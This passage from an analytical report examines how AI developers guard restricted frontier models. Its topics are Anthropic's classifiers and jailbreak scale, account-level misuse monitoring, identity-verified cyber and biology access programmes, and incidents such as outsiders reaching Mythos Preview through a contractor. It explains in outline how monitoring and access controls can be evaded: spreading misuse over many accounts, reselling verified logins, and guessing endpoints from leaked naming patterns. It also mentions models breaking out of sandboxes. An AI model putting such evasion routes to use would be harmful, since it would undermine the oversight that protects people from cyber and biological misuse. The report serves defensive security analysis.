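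Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

This is a reasonable way to decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it means that a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker filters. Similarly, the security duty in the EU's Code of Practice lapses for models that are weaker than a downloadable one. Anthropic also intends to use the scale to decide its own response, so unless outsiders score jailbreaks too, only Anthropic will be rating the failures of its filter.

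### Fewer blocks since the summer

Anthropic has since narrowed the filters several times. The biology classifier was the least precise, blocking almost all biology questions when Fable launched. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* cover the two new versions that followed. All the figures below are Anthropic's own.

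| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | Over 99% of the Amazon technique blocked, more false alarms |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 (cyber 60%, biology 40%) |

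Blocks can drop because the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because the company has relaxed its rules, or because the filter misses more attacks. The September drop came partly from relaxed rules, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic states that the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. That claim matters more than the 55% figure, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

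The company's claim about jailbreaks has also weakened. In June it reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak. With Fable 5.1 it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" one, which does not rule out a jailbreak rated high on the new scale.

The filters still interfere with ordinary work. According to the developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench because the cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking. By paddo's reading of Anthropic's system card, every successful attack in the company's own tests ran on the fallback model, Opus. If so, the filter kept attackers away from the stronger model, and the remaining weakness was in Opus.

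### Why a good filter still needs monitoring

Serious misuse is rare, and this makes even a very accurate filter hard to act on. Suppose Fable handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, though 5% is close to the ceiling that Anthropic reported for all fallbacks.)

- Harmful sessions flagged: 99% of 100 = 99
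- Harmless sessions flagged: 5% of 999,900 = 49,995
- Total flags: 50,094

Only about one flag in 500 is correct. That rate is tolerable if a flag just means that a weaker model answers, but it makes flags useless as grounds for closing an account. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours.

Looking at all of an account's sessions together makes misuse much easier to find. Suppose 50,000 accounts have 20 sessions each, and all the harmful sessions come from five accounts. Those five would get about 20 flags each, while a harmless account would get one on average. If the false alarms were random, the chance of any harmless account reaching ten flags would be under one in a thousand. A reviewer could then check five accounts instead of 50,094 flags.

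In practice, however, false alarms would be concentrated among customers such as virologists and security engineers, who would set off the filter every day. Their alert counts would look much like an attacker's, so monitoring does not remove the need for identity checks to tell them apart.

Counting flags per account also fails if the attacker uses many accounts. If the 100 harmful sessions came from 100 accounts, each would have at most one flag, while about 64% of the harmless accounts would have at least one by chance. To find the attacker, the provider has to compare what the accounts were doing, which is possible only if it has kept the conversations.

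### Thirty days of data, and the objection to it

Anthropic made this argument when it began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals had stolen business customers' logins, and that such theft is hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour over time.

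Many businesses had contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them without breaking privacy rules. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raised the concern that governments might gain access to the data used for safety monitoring.

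Anthropic made a partial concession on 1 September. Its new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

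Sending warnings to the customer suits a bank whose credentials have leaked, because the bank wants to know. It works less well when the customer is dishonest. A reseller proxy that qualified for the scheme would receive the warnings about its own traffic and could ignore them. Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible customers, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how Anthropic chooses them. OpenAI is testing a different design, in which its systems send a narrow safety signal to OpenAI without exposing the customer's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That would at least let OpenAI find out about a dishonest customer.

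As of November, the Anthropic scheme was still in a private beta with companies including Stripe and Salesforce. The 30-day rule remains the default, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications until the scheme is ready. The real-time classifiers still run on this traffic, but by Anthropic's reasoning, checking each conversation and then discarding it is not enough. For these customers, the company has therefore temporarily given up a protection it considers necessary. Restricting the offer to internal use probably keeps the risk small.

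### Where the separation ends

Fable and Mythos differ only in the software that runs around the model. In Anthropic's API tests on ordinary harmful requests, where that software is not involved, 96.9% of Fable's responses and 97.1% of Mythos's were harmless. Both have the same safety training in their weights, and the difference in hacking and biology comes from the classifiers.

This design lets Anthropic train one model rather than two and change the safeguards without retraining it. For example, Anthropic replaced the cyber classifier less than three weeks after the export order. It was also able to cut off every user of both models on 12 June. These advantages depend on the weights staying on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control.

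Someone who stole the weights could use the model without any classifiers, including those that Mythos keeps. Anthropic's system card says that a highly capable state attacker that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not think that such states are currently prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

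The public release probably creates more copies of the weights to guard, even though customers do not receive them. Fable is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, and serving millions of people takes many machines. Each copy contains the whole model, including the abilities that Fable's users are not supposed to use.

An attacker also does not need the file if an endpoint, an address that accepts requests, has its filters off. Mythos is such an endpoint for cybersecurity, and Anthropic keeps admitting more people to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply through its recently expanded verification programmes. Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. This access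 is narrower than a general chat window because the product sets the task. Still, each new customer has its own staff and passwords, and a criminal who steals a Mythos login has no cyber classifier to get past.

The blogger thezvi raises a doubt about how Anthropic judges the model underneath Fable's classifiers. Each version scores somewhat higher on the tests for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic concludes that it has not crossed the next threshold, but does not say what score would have led it to a different conclusion. That judgement determines how strongly Anthropic has to guard the weights, so an error there would matter more than a few missed jailbreaks, and even excellent classifiers would not correct it.

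According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also limited version 5.2 during training, holding back its gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both have this limit, and a stolen copy would too.

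## Identity checks for restricted models at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified access to security professionals, whose work the companies' classifiers would otherwise often block. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April and rebuilt it in October.

### OpenAI: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

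OpenAI already checked the identity of organisations that wanted its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to involve a government photo ID from a permitted country and to help OpenAI connect a real person to any harmful request that got past the filters. OpenAI used this check to control who could use a model. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began on 5 February 2026, also made the strength of the safeguards depend on who the user was.

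OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a product or from someone preparing an attack. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer interruptions. Teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invite-only group. Verified users were still forbidden to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

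On 14 April OpenAI added more tiers and a new model for the highest tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 retrained to refuse less in legitimate security work. The model could also analyse compiled software for malware and flaws without the source code. Anthropic relaxes the filters around one set of weights, whereas OpenAI trained some of the permissiveness into the weights, so a stolen cyber model would already be permissive.

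In June OpenAI described Trusted Access for Cyber as the governance model for Daybreak, its suite of security products. By late November there were two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Individual adults and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and vulnerability research and, with some exceptions, is for organisations.

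The tier also determines which models become more permissive. With Blue, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier general models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red organisations can also use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved network addresses.

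Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In the Codex coding app, users must then turn it on themselves, because it is off by default. This is sensible because it keeps a security team's routine work under the usual safeguards.

Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI forbids them to resell the access, forward other people's requests through it, or build it into a product for outsiders, so a reseller proxy would violate its terms. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

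### Anthropic's three tiers

For six months Anthropic ran both Project Glasswing, for Mythos, and the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October a replacement for both, with three tiers that all include Mythos models. The details below come from Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

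| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

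Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference.

The tiers differ greatly in practice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the safeguards blocked the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing and 34 attempts (68%) succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists a score of 67.6% for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards. For this kind of task, Red Team Access is therefore nearly the same as unfiltered access, although real-time blocks remain for things like deploying ransomware.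 A mistaken approval for Red Team Access matters much more than one for Defense Access, so it makes sense that Anthropic asks for more evidence.

### What an applicant has to prove

Suppose a six-person firm that tests other companies' security applies for Red Team Access. The process goes roughly like this:

1. An administrator applies from the firm's own account. They need a physical government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and give the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
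2. The firm proves that it does this work. One strong item in its own name is enough, such as a recent credit for reporting a publicly catalogued vulnerability, or a recognised testing accreditation. Otherwise it needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the last year.
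3. The firm attests that it has certain security controls. These include strong login protection, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks.
4. Anthropic reviews the application. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits.
5. The firm applies again to work for clients, because the first approval covers only its own systems. In a *managed service*, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only finished, reviewed work.
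6. The administrator assigns the access to a workspace and adds the testers named in the application. If the number of users goes over the limit, every workspace loses access until the firm is back within it.

The login protection is *phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication*, which usually means a hardware security key or a passkey stored on a device. The device holds a secret that works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page captures nothing useful. Defense Access customers have until 15 December to adopt it. They must also give up long-lived API keys, which are passwords for software and work for anyone who copies them. Anthropic recommends that a customer's servers instead prove their identity each time they need credentials, and receive short-lived ones.

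These requirements protect well against stolen logins. Anthropic can enforce some of them, since a workspace with the wrong kind of API key stays inactive. For background checks and controlled devices, it relies on the customer's attestation. This is weaker, but a false attestation would give Anthropic clear grounds to remove the customer.

### Using Mythos without joining

Enterprise customers who use Mythos through Claude Security skip these checks. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), an administrator turns the product on and a user selects a code repository. Mythos scans the code and returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix. The user cannot send Mythos a prompt. If they then repair the code interactively, they use whatever models their organisation already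 has.

Anthropic reasons that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. Claude Security prevents this, which an identity check can't do. Its findings still carry some risk. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, but a customer could presumably scan a copy of open-source software that thousands of companies run. An attacker would value a list of unpatched flaws in that software, though they would have to write the exploits without Mythos's help.

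Anthropic now also accepts applications from companies that want to use Defense Access to build such restricted products for their own customers. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, those companies could only register their interest. Applications remain closed for products that let outsiders prompt the model.

### The programmes for biologists

Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift the biology safeguards, so Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. On 27 August Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would stay on Opus-class models for now, because Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development questions. It was setting up an access programme for Mythos-class models with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through it.

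OpenAI has a similar programme, which requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose consistent with its mission. The last condition probably works better in biology than in cybersecurity. A reviewer can compare a proposed virus study with the laboratory's publications, whereas almost any organisation can say it needs to defend its computers.

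### The two cyber programmes compared

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who the provider checks | Individuals and organisations for Blue, organisations for Red | Individuals and organisations for Defense Access, organisations for the higher tiers |
| Who does the checking | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access |
| What approval is tied to | A named organisation, workspace or API project, plus listed network addresses for API use of GPT-6 Cyber | A named organisation and its workspaces or roles, with user limits and company devices in the higher tiers |
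| What the provider logs | Approval does not include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately | Anthropic requires data retention, but some customers have an exemption |
| How access ends | An administrator can switch it off; the help page gives no procedure for OpenAI to withdraw approval | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time; going over the user limit suspends it |

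A GPT-6 Cyber project with zero data retention must use Private Safety Processing. This is probably the safety-signal system that OpenAI previewed as an alternative to Anthropic's data logging.

### What an identity check leaves open

If Anthropic approves the six-person firm, it has substantial advantages over dealing with an anonymous account. It knows which company opened the account and who administers it. If monitoring later detects suspicious activity, Anthropic can contact a real company, and anyone it removes will need another convincing identity to return.

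The check does not establish who is typing, what they want the answer for, or where the answer goes. A tester at the firm might ask for help breaking into a retailer's website. The retailer may have hired the firm, or it may be a former employer against whom the tester holds a grudge, and the conversation could look the same either way. When in-house and government red teams apply, Anthropic asks them for a general promise that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but it doesn't check each test. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Request Daybreak Access* form that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and relies on them in combination with other safeguards.

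Someone with a clean record can pass the photo check and then sell the login. Passkeys protect well against theft but do little to stop a willing seller, who can hand over the device or send the buyer's requests. Resellers also use fraudulent sign-ups in bulk, so a single convincing identity is weaker evidence. An honest customer may also give access to more people than it intends. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a company with 100 users and five security staff gives all 100 the relaxed safeguards. Enterprise customers can restrict access by role.

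**Insiders.** Anthropic requires evidence about the firm and its team, but misuse may come from one employee. As an invented example, suppose each approved user independently has a 1% chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it. An organisation with 25 users then has a 22% chance of at least one such case in a year, and one with 75 users has a 53% chance. Anthropic's user limits therefore reduce the risk considerably, but no identity check on the organisation can eliminate it.

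**Affiliates and contractors.** An approval covers one Claude organisation, so a company with several must apply for each. Outside testing firms must apply for themselves. However, a contractor with a company login and laptop looks just like an employee. At OpenAI, a user with only Blue access gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their workspace has Red approval, so OpenAI relies partly on the customer to decide who belongs in the workspace.

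OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models through other companies' clouds, where they depend on the cloud provider for some of the monitoring. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models on such platforms because it had less information there about who was making a request and why. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several developers, doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review automated safety warnings. Anthropic requires that review by default, so on Bedrock it offers the cyber programme only to customers that already have a data retention exemption, which means Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. Other customers can't join there even if they would accept monitoring. Anthropic has presumably vetted the exempt customers more closely, and it is working to extend the programme to the rest.

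The exemption is also a problem outside Bedrock, because a customer with Red Team Access and zero data retention faces few cyber filters and leaves no stored conversations to examine.

Withdrawing access also has limits, because the provider can block further requests but cannot take back an exploit that the model has already written and someone has saved.

### Who gets left out

Access to the strongest models is valuable to defenders. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Even a much smaller number would put organisations outside the programme at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's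 kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the most advanced tools, in an industry where being ahead used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure.

OpenAI anticipated this objection. In April the company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria that it would automate over time. Its current criteria include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which OpenAI staff have to judge. Automated approval was realistic for access to models that refuse slightly less often, but OpenAI has understandably been more selective with its strongest cyber models.

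An individual with Defense Access at Anthropic can use Mythos 5.2, although with more blocks than a red team. At OpenAI, the same person would normally get reduced refusals only on GPT-6 Sol and earlier general models. Neither company normally lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers. A penetration tester who works alone could set up a company, but unless it had an accreditation or a credited vulnerability, it would need two certified testers to meet Anthropic's requirements.

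For routine defensive work, approval can be quick. In the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), an independent researcher describes how Claude blocked some security work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. This was one person's experience of the simpler spring programme. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

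Anthropic also helps some defenders without giving them access to a permissive model. Anthropic (2026) launched a free service on 8 October that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models. It had already set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. This works well for volunteers who maintain a widely used library and need someone to find its flaws, but it does less for a small security company whose larger competitor has Red Team Access.

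Defenders outside the United States have more difficulty getting access, because some reasons for refusal are beyond their control. In October Anthropic listed the local legal environment and the risks that someone might divert the capabilities or that an authority might compel access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A government could order an approved company to hand over its login, but a hospital in that country has the same need to defend itself and cannot change its location by submitting a better application. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government, which has also approved lists of partners for some models. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad. Its expansion of Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than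 fifteen countries.

Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires the name on an applicant's evidence to match the person or organisation it verifies, so a researcher who reports flaws under a pseudonym may have to reveal their identity. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without filters. A security firm's stored conversations may contain details of its clients' unfixed weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the provider. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would reduce this risk for eligible companies, but individual researchers do not yet have this option.

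Published enrolment figures are incomplete. In April OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In June teiss reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing included about 200 organisations. Neither company's programme page gives the number of applicants or refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether small firms or foreign applicants fail more often than others.

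## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, April 2026

The identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic apply to customers. AI companies also give access to suppliers, such as the firms they pay to test their models. In April 2026, a small online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of these suppliers. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, and its source said the group had been using the model for two weeks by then.

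### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and admitted about 40 other organisations. They were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. It wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable.

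Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the June expansion to about 200 organisations added industries such as power, healthcare and communications. By then, the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Anthropic had also used it to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers confirmed more than 90% of the 1,752 serious findings they checked. An outsider with the same access could presumably have found many of the same flaws.

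The model lacked safeguards strong enough for a public release, so its approval depended mainly on who the users were. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, describes Glasswing as restricted to "secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls". The unauthorised users got in through a vendor's environment.

### What the group said and what Anthropic confirmed

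Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on one unnamed person and on documentation its reporters saw. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to look for information about unreleased AI models. According to longer extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source had permission to use Anthropic models for contract work evaluating them. The group then used Anthropic's naming habits to guess where to find Mythos. Some of those habits had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup that works with several top developers.

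| | What the source told Bloomberg | What Anthropic said in April |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos Preview? | Yes, with screenshots and a live demonstration | It was investigating a report that they had |
| Route | A contractor's access and an educated guess | The report concerned a vendor's environment |
| Period | Regularly since 7 April | Nothing |
| Purpose | Simple websites and no hacking prompts, partly to avoid detection | Nothing |
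| Other unreleased models | Many | Nothing |
| Effect on Anthropic's own systems | Nothing | No evidence of any |

The live demonstration is good evidence that the source could use the model that day. It is much less certain that the purpose was harmless, because that claim depends on the word of someone who feared reprisals and had a strong motive to make the use sound innocent.

Most accounts agree that access began on 7 April. Two differ, probably by mistake. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, says it began in February, on the day of the model's debut, but Anthropic did not announce the model until April. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, says the group got in "just days after" the release, but also that it had used the model since launch.

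The date the access ended is harder to establish. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Anthropic could presumably cut off the access quickly, since nobody reported that the weights had left its servers, but it does not seem to have announced when it did so.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation as of early December. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* covers the filing for Anthropic's share offering, including an error during tests with an outside partner, but does not mention the April access. This is weak evidence that the filing omits it, because the filing has about 94 pages of risk factors and the article is short.

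### Which controls failed

The failure seems to have been a familiar one, though this is partly inference because neither Anthropic nor the vendor has published a technical account. An adviser quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

Anthropic needed a list of every place where Mythos Preview was running and everyone who could use it. With that list, staff could have checked on launch day whether an old contractor account could use the new model. The EU's Code of Practice describes a register of devices that hold model weights, but this would not have been enough, because a contractor can use a model without holding a copy.

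The contractor had permission to use some Anthropic models. If the same permission worked for Mythos, somebody had probably granted it for a whole group of models that included new ones by default. The guess would have been useless if Anthropic had granted permission to each person for each model by name. The source's claim about other unreleased models, if true, suggests that the gap was older than Mythos and that Anthropic used the same access controls for its most dangerous model as for the rest.

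Expiring credentials might have helped if the contractor's job had ended, since the permission should then have lapsed. The reports leave unclear whether it had. The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed, while Bloomberg's wording, "have performed contract work", could mean that the job was over. An expiry date would have changed little if the contractor was still employed.

Alerts on unusual use were harder to get right because the group deliberately kept to mundane requests, which a filter for hacking would have missed. But building websites day after day is unusual for an evaluation account, and Anthropic had only about 50 approved organisations' accounts to watch.

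An audit of suppliers should have covered how each one stored its permissions and who could use them. Details from Mercor's breach helped the group exploit access that came from another supplier. An auditor at Mercor might reasonably have treated a naming format as trivial.

With so many people involved, some failure was likely. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. If 1% of 2,000 people misused their access or let someone else in each year, there would be about 20 cases.

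### The RUSI taskforce's framework

In May the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a guide to this kind of risk, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The guide, produced with support from Google, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It covers outside evaluation of closed models, the kind of work Bloomberg's source did.

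They divide access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings or the ability to retrain it, and white-box access includes the weights and training data. They also name seven risks:

- *Model theft*: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- *Capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
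- *Model manipulation*: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden behaviour.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets past the safeguards of an unaltered model.
- *Accidental exposure*: an error or poor protection reveals sensitive information.
- *Credential compromise*: someone exploits an evaluator's access after obtaining the credentials.
- *Access persistence*: access stays on after the authorised period, and someone exploits it.

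*Weaponisation*, the use of the model to do real harm, is a possible outcome of these.

The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access, from sending prompts to controlling the hardware, contributes to each of these risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means the access clearly helps, and low means it contributes only indirectly. The ability to change a model's weights, for example, is rated high for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and persistence.

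Hurel and colleagues do not discuss the Mythos incident, so its place in the matrix is a matter of judgement. The group reportedly only sent prompts, which corresponds to the row for "query and inference":

| Risk | Rating for query access | April incident |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | None reported |
| Model theft | Medium | None reported |
| Weaponisation | Medium | The source denied any hacking |
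| Credential compromise | Medium | The best fit, since the group exploited a contractor's access |
| Access persistence | Medium | Possible, if the contract had ended |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | None reported |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Contributed, since the group's bots looked for details left on unsecured websites |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | None reported |

The incident fits the definition of credential compromise well but not perfectly. In the definition, an adversary obtains an evaluator's credentials, whereas here the person with the permission seems to have belonged to the group.

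The ratings also depend on the kind of access, not the model. Prompting Mythos Preview gets the same medium rating for weaponisation as prompting an ordinary chatbot, which seems too low for a model that writes working exploits. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to change, so a developer could raise them for its own models.

They list a model's name among the least sensitive things an evaluator learns, but rightly warn that seemingly low-risk access can lead to something worse. In April, a naming pattern was enough to lead the group to the model.

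Their recommended safeguards include close counterparts to four of the five controls above: least privilege (giving each person only the access they need), automatic expiry, monitoring for anomalies, and a security assessment of evaluators before they get access. The fifth control, an inventory of running copies, is missing. They assign the technical measures to developers and most of the rest to developers and evaluators jointly. Joint responsibility is reasonable, but each side can easily assume that the other has checked.

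Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a misconfigured third-party test environment later let Claude models running without cyber safeguards get into real computer systems.

### Cathedral's intrusion in October

In October outsiders got into Anthropic's business systems, again through a supplier, though they did not reach a model. Cathedral, a startup that does cyber work for the US government, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Its researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through other companies' business software that Anthropic uses. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages.

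Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Both companies agree that Cathedral got in through software suppliers. Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic believes Cathedral exaggerated the national security consequences and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did in the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

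Both companies stood to gain from their own version of events. Cathedral sells protection against attacks like this one and has contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic had filed for its share offering hours before the story came out, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but said outside apps connected to company systems were a problem for the whole industry. Security researchers cited by TRT Haber saw a lapse in basic security hygiene rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

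Anthropic's milder reading is mostly right where the separation of approved and unrestricted access is concerned. Cathedral did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, so no model left its certified configuration. However, the Slack messages included discussion of frontier models, and a list of customer contacts would help anyone trying to trick an approved user into giving up a login.

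### No known harm, but no known alarm

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Nothing comparable is public about the April incident. Anthropic said then that it was investigating a report, which suggests that it learned of the group from Bloomberg, and Bloomberg knew because someone involved had talked.

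No public report has linked the group to an attack. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also found no direct harm, though it said severe harm was possible. Anthropic said the access had not spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. That is reassuring about a network break-in, but it does not show what the group did with Mythos, because the group could use the model without leaving the vendor's environment.

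Stored conversations could show what the group used the model for. The known use lasted 14 days, so the 30-day storage rule Anthropic introduced in June would have covered all of it. Anthropic has not said whether it had the group's prompts or, if it did, whether they were really about websites.

The people who talk to reporters are also likely to be the harmless ones, since a criminal gang with the same access would have kept quiet. If Anthropic missed two weeks of daily use by hobbyists, it could have missed other unauthorised users. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. That does not follow, because the group needed a contractor with genuine permission, and a foreign intelligence service would have had to find or recruit one, though it would have had about 50 organisations and their suppliers to choose from.

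## The US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

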